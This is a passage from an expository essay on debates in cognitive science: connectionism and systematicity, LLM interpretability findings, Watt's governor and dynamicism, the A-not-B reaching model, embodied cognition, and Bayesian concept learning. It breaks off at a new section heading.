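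In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford object to the fourth step. They argue that many connectionists were already trying to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be what separated the two camps.

### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a member of Rumelhart and McClelland's group, made the most detailed of these attempts. He agreed that representations have parts in a sense, but denied that the parts stay the same wherever they occur. The coffee in a cup is a hot liquid, the coffee in a can is a powder and the coffee on a tree is a bean, so a network might represent "coffee" by a somewhat different pattern in each case. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that reasoning needs parts that stay the same. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but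 only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

In 1990 Smolensky published a general method for storing structures in patterns of activity, the *tensor product*. It represents each thing and each role by a list of numbers, and combines a thing with its role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Suppose John is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1), and that the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Then:

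- John as lover is (1, 1, 1, 1), and Mary as loved one is (1, −1, −1, 1). Their sum, (2, 0, 0, 2), represents "John loves Mary".
- Mary as lover is (1, 1, −1, −1), and John as loved one is (1, −1, 1, −1). Their sum, (2, 0, 0, −2), represents "Mary loves John".

To find the lover in the first pattern, the network multiplies each half of the pattern by the lover list and adds the products, which gives (2 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 2 and (0 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 2. The result, (2, 2), is twice the pattern for John. The same steps applied to the second pattern give (2, −2), twice the pattern for Mary. Four units can therefore store either thought, and the same method builds both.

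None of the four numbers in (2, 0, 0, 2) is "the John part", because John and Mary both contribute to all of them. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part that isn't physically present cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain how thoughts lead to other thoughts. For Smolensky, the causes are the activity of the units, and the symbolic description is a useful approximation, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

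Whether this is an alternative to the classical thesis or an implementation of it depends on how literally a symbol must contain its parts. Smolensky's scheme has structure, and processes that use it, but not the kind of structure that symbols written on a tape have. The scheme shows that step 4 of the argument is false if that step means that networks cannot represent structure at all, but it doesn't show that a network will acquire this structure without a designer building it in. Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), list the scheme among several attempts to meet the challenge and say that it was generally unclear whether any had succeeded. Philosophers were still reopening the question twenty years later, in the collection *The architecture of cognition* (2014).

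### Evidence from large language models

Large language models are networks with billions of weights that learn mainly by correcting their errors in predicting the next word of a text. No one gives them a grammar, yet they routinely write sentences that distinguish John's love for Mary from Mary's for John. The claim that networks need built-in symbols to do this in practice is therefore no longer plausible. The question now is whether these networks have developed something like symbols, and researchers can look inside them to investigate.

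Yukang Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 on language models that had to continue sequences of arbitrary items arranged in an abstract pattern, such as ABA. They identified three stages of processing. Early components converted the items into something like variables, which stood for "first item" or "second item" whatever the items were. Middle components predicted which variable should come next, and later ones retrieved the item that belonged to it. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a process that responds to structure.

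In another 2025 study, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a smaller network of the same type on short programs in which one variable might take its value from another. To find the value of *c*, for example, the network might have to trace *c* to *b*, and *b* to the number 5. It first guessed numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally developed a mechanism that followed the chain. The network had no built-in operation for linking variables to values.

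Other results from the same year fit the connectionist side better. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns, a task much like the old one with verbs. English speakers consistently add "-ness" to adjectives in "-ish", but adjectives in "-ous" may take either "-ness" or "-ity". A model based on rules and a model based on similarity to known words predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the consistent types of adjective, but the similarity model did much better for the variable types. The frequency of individual words also affected GPT-J's choices, even for the consistent types, which we would not expect from a pure rule.

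Joseph Denning and colleagues tested almost exactly the pair of thoughts in the systematicity argument. They compared the internal patterns that four language models produced for sentences in which the same participants kept or exchanged roles. People judge two sentences to be less alike in meaning when the roles are reversed, but the models' overall patterns hardly reflected the difference. Some components tracked who did what to whom, so the information was available, but it influenced the models' representations less than it influences people's judgements.

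Together these findings suggest that networks can learn mechanisms that resemble symbol manipulation and use them alongside judgements of similarity. In 1988 Pinker and Prince described a similar position, "revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism", in which networks might lead to new discoveries about symbols instead of replacing them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the variables found by Yang and colleagues are a classical system implemented in a network. But they had expected such implementations to contribute little to psychology, and explaining how a system acquires symbols by learning to predict words would be a considerable contribution.

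The studies are much weaker evidence about people, because a language model trains on far more text than a child hears and could produce similar behaviour in a different way. GPT-J dates from 2021, so newer models may differ from it.

### How much the connectionists rejected

The second premise of the shared-theory argument is that later approaches ended agreement on the computational theory of mind. Connectionists rejected the classical thesis, or at least denied that it describes how the mind literally works, but they kept the broad one, so their challenge did not end agreement on it. In Rumelhart and McClelland's model, a pattern of units represents the sounds of a verb, and the network computes another pattern from it. Smolensky's method is also a proposal about how to represent things.

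Pinker and Prince describe a more radical possibility, *eliminative connectionism*, in which researchers would explain a network's behaviour purely by its physical properties, and talk of symbols would be only a rough summary. Some philosophers welcomed networks because they hoped to do without beliefs and meanings. Connectionist modellers, however, kept saying what their units stood for, because otherwise no one could have told whether an output was "gave" or "gived". Later researchers who described networks as dynamical systems moved further away from representation.

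The premise is more accurate for the psychologists and programmers whose partnership had depended on symbols and rules, because they now disagreed about what a model of the mind should contain. But agreement on symbols had never been complete, as the debate over mental images shows.

### Whether the dispute reduced contact

For at least the first decade of this disagreement, connectionists and classicists kept using and criticising each other's work, which suggests that it did not fragment the field. At the Cognitive Science Society's 1984 conference in Boulder, Colorado, Rumelhart presented a paper on how cognition emerges from "sub-symbolic" processes, and Pylyshyn presented "Why computation requires symbols". Seidenberg and Plaut recall that a single issue of the journal *Cognition* carried three long critiques of connectionism. Chater and Oaksford replied in the same journal. The argument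 also reached an electronic mailing list on artificial intelligence, where Prince and Pinker (1988) told connectionists that they had to choose: either networks make specific predictions that explain some things and not others, or they can do anything and explain nothing without the rules they implement.

The exchanges also crossed disciplines. Two psychologists had built a computer model of a problem from linguistics and tested it against records of children's speech. A psychologist and a linguist then used facts about English grammar, and more records of children's speech, to find the model's faults. By the definition used here, this exchange is as good an example of cohesion as the canary experiment, although the participants agreed about much less.

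One collaboration is especially hard to reconcile with a split. By 1993 Prince, the critic of connectionism, and Smolensky, its defender, had together developed *optimality theory*, which became one of the leading theories of sound patterns in language. In this theory, a grammar is a ranked list of constraints, and a word may violate one constraint to satisfy a higher-ranked one. Prince did not become a connectionist, but the theory drew partly on the mathematics of Smolensky's earlier research on connectionist networks that settle into whichever state best satisfies many competing constraints.

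Some signs suggest that the dispute affected who worked with whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that facts about neurons imply very little about how people reason, so a psychologist who agreed had little reason to consult neuroscientists. A psychologist who preferred networks had more reason to consult them, but perhaps less reason to read formal grammars. Seidenberg and Plaut say that the ideas behind the past-tense model spread through much of language research and shifted its focus from abstract descriptions of what speakers know to the statistics of the language they hear. A psychologist who made that shift could find a large collection of recorded speech more useful than a linguist's theory.

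The published debate is also biased evidence, because it records the people who kept arguing and not those who left. From 1987, neural network researchers had their own large annual conference, on neural information processing, which attracted many engineers. A programmer who began attending it instead of the Cognitive Science Society's meetings would not have written a critique in *Cognition* to explain the change.

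## The dynamical and embodied challenges to computation itself

Connectionists gave up symbols and rules but still explained behaviour by what a network's units stand for. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had helped defend networks against the systematicity argument, doubted that explaining behaviour required representations at all. In a 1995 paper, "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", he argued that a part of a steam engine does a difficult job without representing anything. If he was right, and if minds work in a similar way, both the broad and the classical computational theses are false.

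### Watt's governor

An eighteenth-century steam engine turned a heavy flywheel, which drove the machinery of a mill. The machinery needed a steady speed, but the engine sped up when the steam pressure rose and slowed down whenever somebody connected another machine. James Watt solved the problem with a device that millers already used in windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which hang two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. A linkage connects the arms to the valve that admits steam. When the engine runs too fast, the spindle's rotation swings the arms outwards and up, which closes the valve a little and slows the engine. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

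The arms move according to the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt).

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, so the left side is the arm's acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the number of spindle turns per engine turn. The length of an arm is l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction at the hinge. The first term on the right is rotation, which pushes the arms out. The second is gravity, which pulls them down, and the third is friction, which resists movement in either direction.

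When the arms hold a steady angle, rotation and gravity balance, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long and a spindle that turns once a second, the angle is about 60 degrees. At 1.2 turns a second, it is about 70 degrees. If the engine suddenly speeds up from the first rate to the second, the arms start to rise and the valve starts to close, so the engine is already slowing before the arms reach 70 degrees. A second equation gives the change in the engine's speed, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ. The arm angle and the engine speed each appear in the equation for the other, a relationship van Gelder calls *coupling*.

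An engineer could also control the engine by computation. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), sets out the procedure that van Gelder imagined for comparison:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
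4. Move the valve, then go back to step 1.

This governor would need a separate part for each task, and the parts would pass each other numbers that stand for speeds and pressures. It would also work in cycles, with a gap between one measurement and the next. Van Gelder thought a device with one of these features usually has the rest. He argued that Watt's governor has none of them, since it doesn't measure and act in separate steps.

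Van Gelder used the governor to argue that a task which seems to call for calculation may not need any, and that cognition might be more like the arms and the valve than like the four-step procedure. He also gave a psychological example, James Townsend's model of how a lasting desire such as hunger rises and falls as a person acts on it. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) reduced the idea to a slogan, "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis that competes with the computational one. He and the linguist Robert Port had earlier called the computational approach a paradigm in Kuhn's sense and presented their own as another worldview.

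### Whether the arms represent the speed of the engine

Bechtel accepts van Gelder's description of the governor but thinks that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. On his account, one thing represents another if it stands in for the other for the benefit of some user, which here is the valve. A valve can't respond directly to the speed of a wheel, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use.

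Van Gelder had expected this reply. He noted that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answers that the device is so simple that they don't have to, but that anyone who failed to understand it would first need to be told how the arms register the speed. Van Gelder also objected that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. In the example above, the arms are still near 60 degrees when the spindle has reached 1.2 turns a second. Bechtel treats this mismatch as misrepresentation, which any account of representation has to allow. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarm still represents radiation because its purpose is to signal radiation.

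Van Gelder's deepest objection, in his view, was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of "representation" to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't stand in for something it also affects. A scout's report on an enemy army is still a report even if it leads to an attack that changes the army's position.

Bechtel's replies are convincing, but they make representation very common. He compares the governor with fermentation, in which a substance called ADP is available when a cell needs more energy and keeps the process going until the cell has enough. ADP therefore carries information about the cell's energy supply, and the cell uses that information. By the test that the governor's arms passed, ADP seems to represent the energy supply, so yeast would satisfy the broad computational thesis. We learn little about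 minds from a thesis that is also true of yeast, which was roughly Garfield's complaint about the claim that the mind is a computer. An informative thesis would need a stricter test of representation, which the governor may well fail.

Continuous, coupled change is compatible with representation, even if the governor represents nothing. Isaac suggests in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that researchers have relied too much on intuitions about the governor, and offers the MONIAC as a better comparison. The economist Bill Phillips built this machine in 1949, and water flows between its tanks as money flows through an economy. The water levels change together and affect one another, and each plainly stands for something. Van Gelder and Port themselves wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation". They objected to rules that operate on representations, whereas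 the rules in their own models operate on numerical quantities, some of which may happen to represent something.

Neither side has entirely won. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had long praised van Gelder's argument admits that Bechtel may have changed their mind on part of it. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) use the theory of predictive processing to describe the governor as a device that reduces errors in its own predictions, but they conclude that the "model" of the engine belongs to the person describing the governor.

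### Infants who reach for the wrong place

Dynamicists needed an example that involved a real mind. The best known is in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), by the developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, the theorist Gregor Schöner, who trained as a physicist, and Christian Scheier, who had worked on robots. The paper is about an error that Jean Piaget discovered in infants between about seven and twelve months old.

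An infant sits in front of a box with two lids, A and B. An experimenter hides a toy under A, waits a few seconds and lets the infant reach for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy under B while the infant watches. After the delay, many infants still reach for A. Piaget thought they did not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do to find it. The neuroscientist Adele Diamond attributed the error to weak memory and an inability to suppress a habit. She had found that the delay needed to produce the error grows by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to more than ten at a year.

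Smith, Thelen and two colleagues had already shown in 1999 that infants make the same error without a toy. The experimenter just waved a lid and put it down again, so there was no hidden object for the infants to be wrong about. This suggested that the error is about reaching rather than objects.

Their model describes a *field* of activation spread over the places the infant could reach to. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, gives the equation:

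τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

The activation at place x and time t is u(x,t), and the infant reaches to wherever it is highest. The constant τ sets how slowly the field changes. Without input, activation returns to a resting level, h, which is below zero. S is the input from outside the field, which in the infant model comes from the sight of the two lids, the hiding of the toy, and a memory trace of past reaches. The last term adds up how places affect one another. The function σ is close to 0 where activation is low and close to 1 where it is high, so only active places have any influence. The function w is positive for near places and negative for distant ones, so a strong peak supports itself and suppresses activation farther away.

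An example with invented numbers, which leaves out the last term for now, shows how the error arises. The experimenter's action leaves B with 5 units of extra activation, while the memory of earlier reaches keeps 2 extra units at A. If τ is 2 seconds, the extra activation at B after t seconds is 5e^(−t/2). An infant who reaches at once goes to B, because 5 is more than 2. After three seconds, B has only 1.1 extra units, which is less than the 2 at A, so the infant goes to A. If there had been fewer earlier reaches and their memory added only half a unit at A, the infant would still reach to B after the delay.

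In an older infant, h is higher, so the hiding can raise the activation at B enough for the last term to matter. The peak then sustains itself after the cue ends, and the infant reaches correctly. Thelen and her colleagues could thus describe an important developmental change as a change in one number, without supposing that the infant acquires a new concept.

The model led to predictions that did not obviously follow from the older explanations. More reaches to A should produce more errors, and a more noticeable cue at B should survive a longer delay. Smith and others later confirmed the second prediction by comparing infants who waited three seconds with infants who did not wait. The error should also not be specific to infancy, since a memory of past reaches can bias anyone who is unsure of the target. In another experiment, two-year-olds watched someone bury a toy in a sandbox with no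 lids to mark the place. After several searches at A, their searches for a toy at B drifted towards A.

Surprisingly, infants tended to reach correctly if they sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials, or if they wore wrist weights for only one set of trials. If the memory that pulls them towards A is partly a memory of how it feels to reach there, a change in how the arm feels should weaken it. The general view behind this explanation is the *embodiment hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence emerges from an organism's sensory and motor interactions with its environment (Smith, 2005).

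Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, question how embodied the model is. The field has a dimension for location but none for posture or the weight of an arm, so the equation doesn't predict the results with arm weights until someone decides how much a heavier arm should weaken the memory trace. They also doubt that children's behaviour depends on particular ways of responding as much as the theory implies. Munakata had her own connectionist model of the error, in which a network's current activity competes with changes to its connection weights from earlier trials. This is much the same competition between a fading cue and a habit, but it doesn't require a body.

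A second criticism is that reaching may be a poor guide to what infants know. In 1998 Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman showed infants a toy going into B and then a hand taking it out of A. The infants looked longer at this than at a possible event, even after delays that usually lead infants to reach to the wrong place. They seemed to remember where the toy was. A dynamicist can reply that looking doesn't involve the memory of past reaches, so there is no reason to expect the same error. That is fair, but it means that the model explains only one kind of behaviour and doesn't rule out that infants also have a concept of an object.

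József Topál and colleagues proposed in 2008 that infants misread the experimenter, whose smiles and eye contact during the A trials seem to teach them that the toy belongs at A. Infants made fewer errors when the experimenter avoided these signals. The next year, also in *Science*, Smith and two other field theorists replied that social signals affect where infants look and therefore the strength of the cue at B, which their model can accommodate. The model may be too flexible, since almost anything an experimenter does could count as changing the strength of a cue. But it also made the riskier prediction about two-year-olds, which was correct.

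This model may still rely on representations. When the toy is out of sight and the experimenter has stopped pointing it out, an infant can reach correctly for B because a peak at B has lasted. The peak stands in for the toy's location and guides her reach. Schöner and other field theorists later called such peaks representations. Zednik (2011) argues that the explanation resembles computational and connectionist ones more than philosophers had assumed, because it describes the parts of a mechanism as well as a law of behaviour. The most successful dynamical account of a cognitive task therefore conflicts with the classical thesis but fits the broad one.

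### How much work the body and the world do

Embodied cognition is a loose collection of claims that give the body or the surroundings a larger part in thinking. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, says the programme is hard to describe beyond this. The claims differ a good deal in strength, and the weaker ones don't conflict with the computational theory of mind.

A modest claim is that the body shapes people's concepts. In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things by analogy with bodily experience. In their view, people say that prices rise, spirits sink and deadlines approach because they already understand height and distance from experiences such as filling a glass or walking towards a tree. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that concepts consist partly of stored perceptions,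 so thinking of a car partly re-creates the experience of seeing, hearing and driving one. Rolf Zwaan and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2002. They found that people recognised a picture of an eagle faster when its wings matched what they had just read, spread for an eagle in the sky and folded for one in its nest.

Not all of the experiments have replicated. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002 that people were quicker to judge a sentence about moving something away from themselves if they answered by moving a hand away. Eighteen laboratories repeated the experiment two decades later, with the original researchers taking part, and none found a reliable effect. Even if the effects are real, Barsalou's explanation of them still accepts that the mind represents things and processes those representations. He called stored perceptions "perceptual symbols", and he sided with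 the defenders of mental images in a dispute that had run in cognitive science since the 1970s.

A stronger claim is that part of thinking takes place in the environment. In 1994, the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes into gaps, often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Turning it with a button takes about a third of a second, compared with about a second to turn it mentally. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship found its position. Sailors on each side of the ship took the bearings of landmarks and reported them by telephone, another sailor wrote them down, and a plotter drew a line on the chart for each bearing. The lines crossed at the ship's position. Nobody in the crew did the whole calculation, and much of the geometry was built into the chart.

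Hutchins still described cognition in computational terms. He treated the crew, the instruments and the chart together as a computational system, in which information passes from one representation to another. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the skull, so that a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook has some of his beliefs in the notebook. Critics replied that a tool can help someone think without being part of his mind. The two sides disagree about where the mind stops, but both can accept that the notebook contains representations.

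The broad thesis conflicts with the claim that much or all of cognition involves no representations. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots in the 1980s from layers of simple behaviour. One layer turned the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and none of them consulted a map, because the robot could always look again. Robots of the time that built a detailed model of a room before moving were much slower.

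The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued for a general version of this view in 2009, in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*. He drew on ecological psychology, the school of James Gibson, which holds that perceivers can pick up what they need from the light around them without building an inner picture. A standard example from that school is a fielder running to catch a high ball. She could estimate the ball's speed and direction and calculate where it will land. But there is an easier way. If she is already in the right place, and air resistance is small, the angle α of her gaze above the horizontal obeys

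tan α = gt/2v,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the ball left the bat and v is its horizontal speed. Since g and v don't change, tan α grows at a constant rate. If its growth slows down, the ball will fall in front of her and she should run forward. If its growth speeds up, the ball will go over her head and she should run back. She needs no prediction of where the ball will land, only a way of running that keeps the growth steady. Bechtel would presumably say that something in her brain must still stand in for that growth, and the argument over the governor would begin again.

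Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more philosophical argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They point out that a tree's rings correspond to its age but can't be true or false. They hold that the same goes for a brain state that merely corresponds to something outside the brain, and that nobody has explained in physical terms how such a state could get content. They conclude that "basic" mentality, including that of animals and much of human perception, has no content. They make an exception for people who have learned a language, whose thoughts can be true or false.

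### Thinking about things that are not there

The fielder can see the ball, and Watt's arms turn with the flywheel. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that such examples are too easy, and that two other kinds of problem are *representation-hungry*. In the first kind, a person has to think about something that is absent, doesn't exist, or might have happened but didn't. Someone who plans next summer's holiday in February, or wonders whether she would have caught the train if she had skipped breakfast, can't find the answer by looking. In the second kind, the things are present but share no physical feature. A burglar who takes only the valuable objects from a room may leave with a ring, a painting and a stamp. No pattern of light distinguishes these from the other objects, so something in his head must treat them alike.

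Maja Matarić, a member of Brooks's own group, met the first kind of problem around 1990, when she built a robot called Toto from layers of behaviour and wanted it to find its way back to places it had visited. She gave it a map, stored as a memory of landmarks and the connections between them. Toto was still fast and had no central planner.

Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager tried in 2002 to show that even a representation-hungry task might not need representations. They handed people a series of rods and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each. People had to imagine the action, and their answers depended partly on whether the rods had been getting longer or shorter, as a dynamical model predicted. The result supports dynamical models, but the rod was in the person's hand and the object was in view, so it is far from showing that these models can explain how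 people think about absent things, such as next summer's holiday.

Hutto and Myin can accept many of Clark and Toribio's examples, because adults who plan and compare possibilities have language. Animals are harder for them to explain. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays bury peanuts and worms, which the jays prefer. The jays had learned that worms go bad, and they looked for the worms after four hours but for the peanuts after five days. They had evidently kept track of what they had buried, where and how long ago, with none of it in sight. Hutto and Myin would have to say that the jays did this by memory without content, and it isn't obvious how such a memory would differ from a simple representation.

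Clark and Toribio's argument therefore implies that anti-representational explanations can account for much skilled action, but probably not for planning, memory for absent things or abstract thought. The founders of cognitive science, whose early programs proved theorems and answered questions, were most interested in these latter abilities. Bechtel suggests that dynamicists are still useful here because they make people ask whether each explanation needs representations at all.

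### Who rejected the broad thesis

The second premise of the shared-theory argument is that later approaches ended agreement on the computational theory of mind. If that theory is the broad thesis, the premise is true of only a few of these researchers. Barsalou, Lakoff and Johnson revised the account of what concepts are made of, and Hutchins and Clark did the same for where processing happens. Van Gelder denied that the governor represents anything, but he allowed for representation in dynamical models of the mind, and the field model of reaching includes it. Chemero rejects the broad thesis outright. Brooks rejected it for the simple kinds of intelligence he was trying to build, and Hutto and Myin reject it for minds without language.

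The way standard cognitive science is defined makes the challenge look larger. Shapiro, introducing his textbook on embodied cognition, describes it as committed to algorithmic processes on symbolic representations. This is the classical thesis, so anyone who drops symbols counts as departing from the standard view, and most connectionists had already dropped them. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer more carefully separate a strong "ultra" cognitivism from a generic information-processing approach that they consider almost vacuous. A critic of cognitivism may have only the strong version in mind. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* also noted that it takes further philosophical argument to get from the findings to the conclusion that traditional cognitive science is deeply flawed.

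The agreement was never unanimous. Gibson was attacking inner representations in the 1960s, long before the Sloan committee met. Dissent from a handful of philosophers is therefore not enough to show that the agreement ended.

### Whether the dissenters left

Some of the strongest critics have their own societies and journals. Gibson's followers founded the International Society for Ecological Psychology in 1981 and the journal *Ecological Psychology* in 1989. Researchers who built simple robots and simulated animals began a conference series in Paris in 1990, and the journal *Adaptive Behavior* followed in 1992. *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, which publishes much of the philosophy of embodied cognition, began in 2002.

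The dates suggest that these people did not leave cognitive science after a quarrel over computation. The ecological psychologists organised two years after the Cognitive Science Society, and fourteen years before van Gelder wrote about the governor. Many of them had never belonged to the field's alliance of psychologists and programmers, so they are better evidence that cognitive science failed to attract everyone who studied the mind than that it split. Robotics engineers also had practical reasons to prefer robotics conferences, whatever they thought about representations.

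Much of the dispute took place in the field's own journals. Bechtel's reply to van Gelder, the Tetris study and the experiment with rods all appeared in *Cognitive Science*. Van Gelder's hypothesis and the model of infant reaching both appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints comments from researchers in several disciplines alongside each main article. In 2013 the Cognitive Science Society gave Linda Smith its Rumelhart Prize, named after the connectionist David Rumelhart. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* analyses the governor, van Gelder's example of a system that works without computation, using a method that Herbert Simon, one of the inventors of the physical symbol system hypothesis, helped to develop.

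Supporters of the embodied approach don't generally describe themselves as outsiders. One of them, in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls the approach part of cognitive science and expects debate to continue within both the approach and the wider field. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, divide it into four theses: that cognition is embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted and extended. Each arose in opposition to a more traditional view. The four are separable, so a psychologist can accept that people use their surroundings to think without accepting that the mind extends into a notebook. The article appeared in August 2026 in MIT Press's *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, a reference work for the whole field.

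An encyclopedia entry shows that other cognitive scientists think the approach is worth knowing about, but not that they accept its anti-representational part. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on embodied cognition still lists the objection that the approach has no genuine replacement for computational cognitive science, though its supporters dispute this. But a psychologist who models memory with representations can use the field equation, or let her subjects rotate the shapes on the screen, without settling that question first.

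## Bayesian models and the offer of a new common framework

From the 1990s, a growing group of researchers proposed to describe thinking by the rules of probability and leave the argument over symbols, networks and bodies for later. The approach, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, spread quickly. For *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) searched *Psychological Review* for "Bayesian" and found 51 articles, 35 of them from 2005 to 2011. The Bayesians described the problems the mind has to solve, whatever its machinery, so people who disagreed about that machinery, as connectionists and dynamicists did, might still be able to share the approach.

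### The number game

*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a game that Tenenbaum played with eight people. He asked them to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. He showed them a few random numbers that it accepted, and they rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave other powers of two ratings close to 1 and everything else ratings close to 0. But all four numbers are also even, so the program could have been one that accepts every even number, including 10.

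Bayes' rule explains why people could be so confident:

P(h|X) = P(X|h) × P(h) / P(X)

Here h is a hypothesis about which numbers the program accepts, and X is the set of examples. P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the examples. P(X|h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. P(h|X) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after someone sees the examples. P(X) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

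The hypothesis "even numbers" has 50 members up to 100, while "powers of two from 2 to 64" has 6. If the program accepts the even numbers, each draw has a 1 in 50 chance of producing any particular one, so the chance of these four is (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. If it accepts the powers of two, the chance is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. Four even numbers drawn at random would very rarely all be powers of two, so the data favour the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1, before we count prior beliefs. Someone who initially thought "even numbers" ten times as plausible would still favour the powers of two by about 480 to 1.

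The likelihood alone can't explain how people generalise, however. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has just four members, the same four numbers people were shown, so the data favour it over all six powers of two by (6/4)⁴, about 5 to 1. People ignore this hypothesis because it is so contrived, but the model gives it no weight because Tenenbaum left it out. The 5,083 hypotheses he included covered familiar properties, such as being a square or a multiple of ten, and every unbroken range of numbers.

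The model predicts whether 10 belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include 10. After a single example, such as 16, many hypotheses are still plausible, so the predictions are vague. People's ratings were vague too, though people rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple mathematical rule fits. The range from 16 to 23 has 8 members and the range from 15 to 24 has 10, so the four examples are only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as likely under the narrower range. Many ranges therefore remain plausible, and adding up their probabilities gives predictions that fall gradually with distance from the examples, as people's ratings did.

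Psychologists had often explained such results by two mechanisms, one for rules and one for similarity, much as Pinker did for the past tense. Tenenbaum got both patterns from one calculation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, his model's fit to people's ratings was 0.91, compared with 0.74 for a version that relied on similarity alone and 0.47 for one that always chose the narrowest rule. The ratings came from only eight people, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses himself. But a similar model fit even better, at 0.98, in an experiment on learning words. People who saw three Dalmatians, all called "blickets", tended to apply the word only to Dalmatians, presumably because three dogs picked at random were unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

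### What a Bayesian model leaves open

Tenenbaum's model belongs to Marr's computational level, and he did not claim that people multiply fractions in their heads. He suggested that the brain might approximate the model with separate circuits for rules and for similarity. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) compares computational-level explanations to aerodynamics. A physicist can explain what a wing must do to keep a bird in the air without contradicting a biologist who studies the bird's muscles.

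Researchers on both sides of the dispute over symbols have used this freedom. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a learner whose hypotheses are English sentences. It uses a large language model to propose them and Bayes' rule to weigh them. On the connectionist side, a network's learning method can act like a prior over its weights, as Griffiths and colleagues note. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this deliberately by training a network on many small artificial languages drawn from a Bayesian prior. The network could then learn new languages from a handful of examples, a task ordinary networks do badly.

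The common description also showed that some old rival theories were closely related. Roger Shepard had treated similarity as distance in a mental space, while Amos Tversky had defined it by shared features. Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued in 2001 that a version of each theory follows from the same Bayesian analysis.

A few results have been useful in more than one discipline. In 2007 Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out that if Bayesian learners pass a language down a chain, each learning from what the last one said, the language should drift until it reflects the learners' priors, whatever it was like at the start. The result concerns how languages evolve, but it also applies to stories or drawings that people reproduce from memory. Psychologists later used it to measure priors by running such chains in the laboratory and seeing where they ended up.

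Someone still has to choose the hypotheses, and the old dispute returned over that choice. In 2010 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a Bayesian manifesto beside a reply by James McClelland and others, including Linda Smith, who had studied infant reaching. They objected that Bayesians usually start from ready-made structures, such as trees, rules or lists of concepts, which they considered at best approximate descriptions of what emerges as a child or a network learns. Bayes' rule itself favours neither side, but a modeller who writes down 5,083 well-defined hypotheses may be favouring ready-made structures.

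### The charge of fundamentalism

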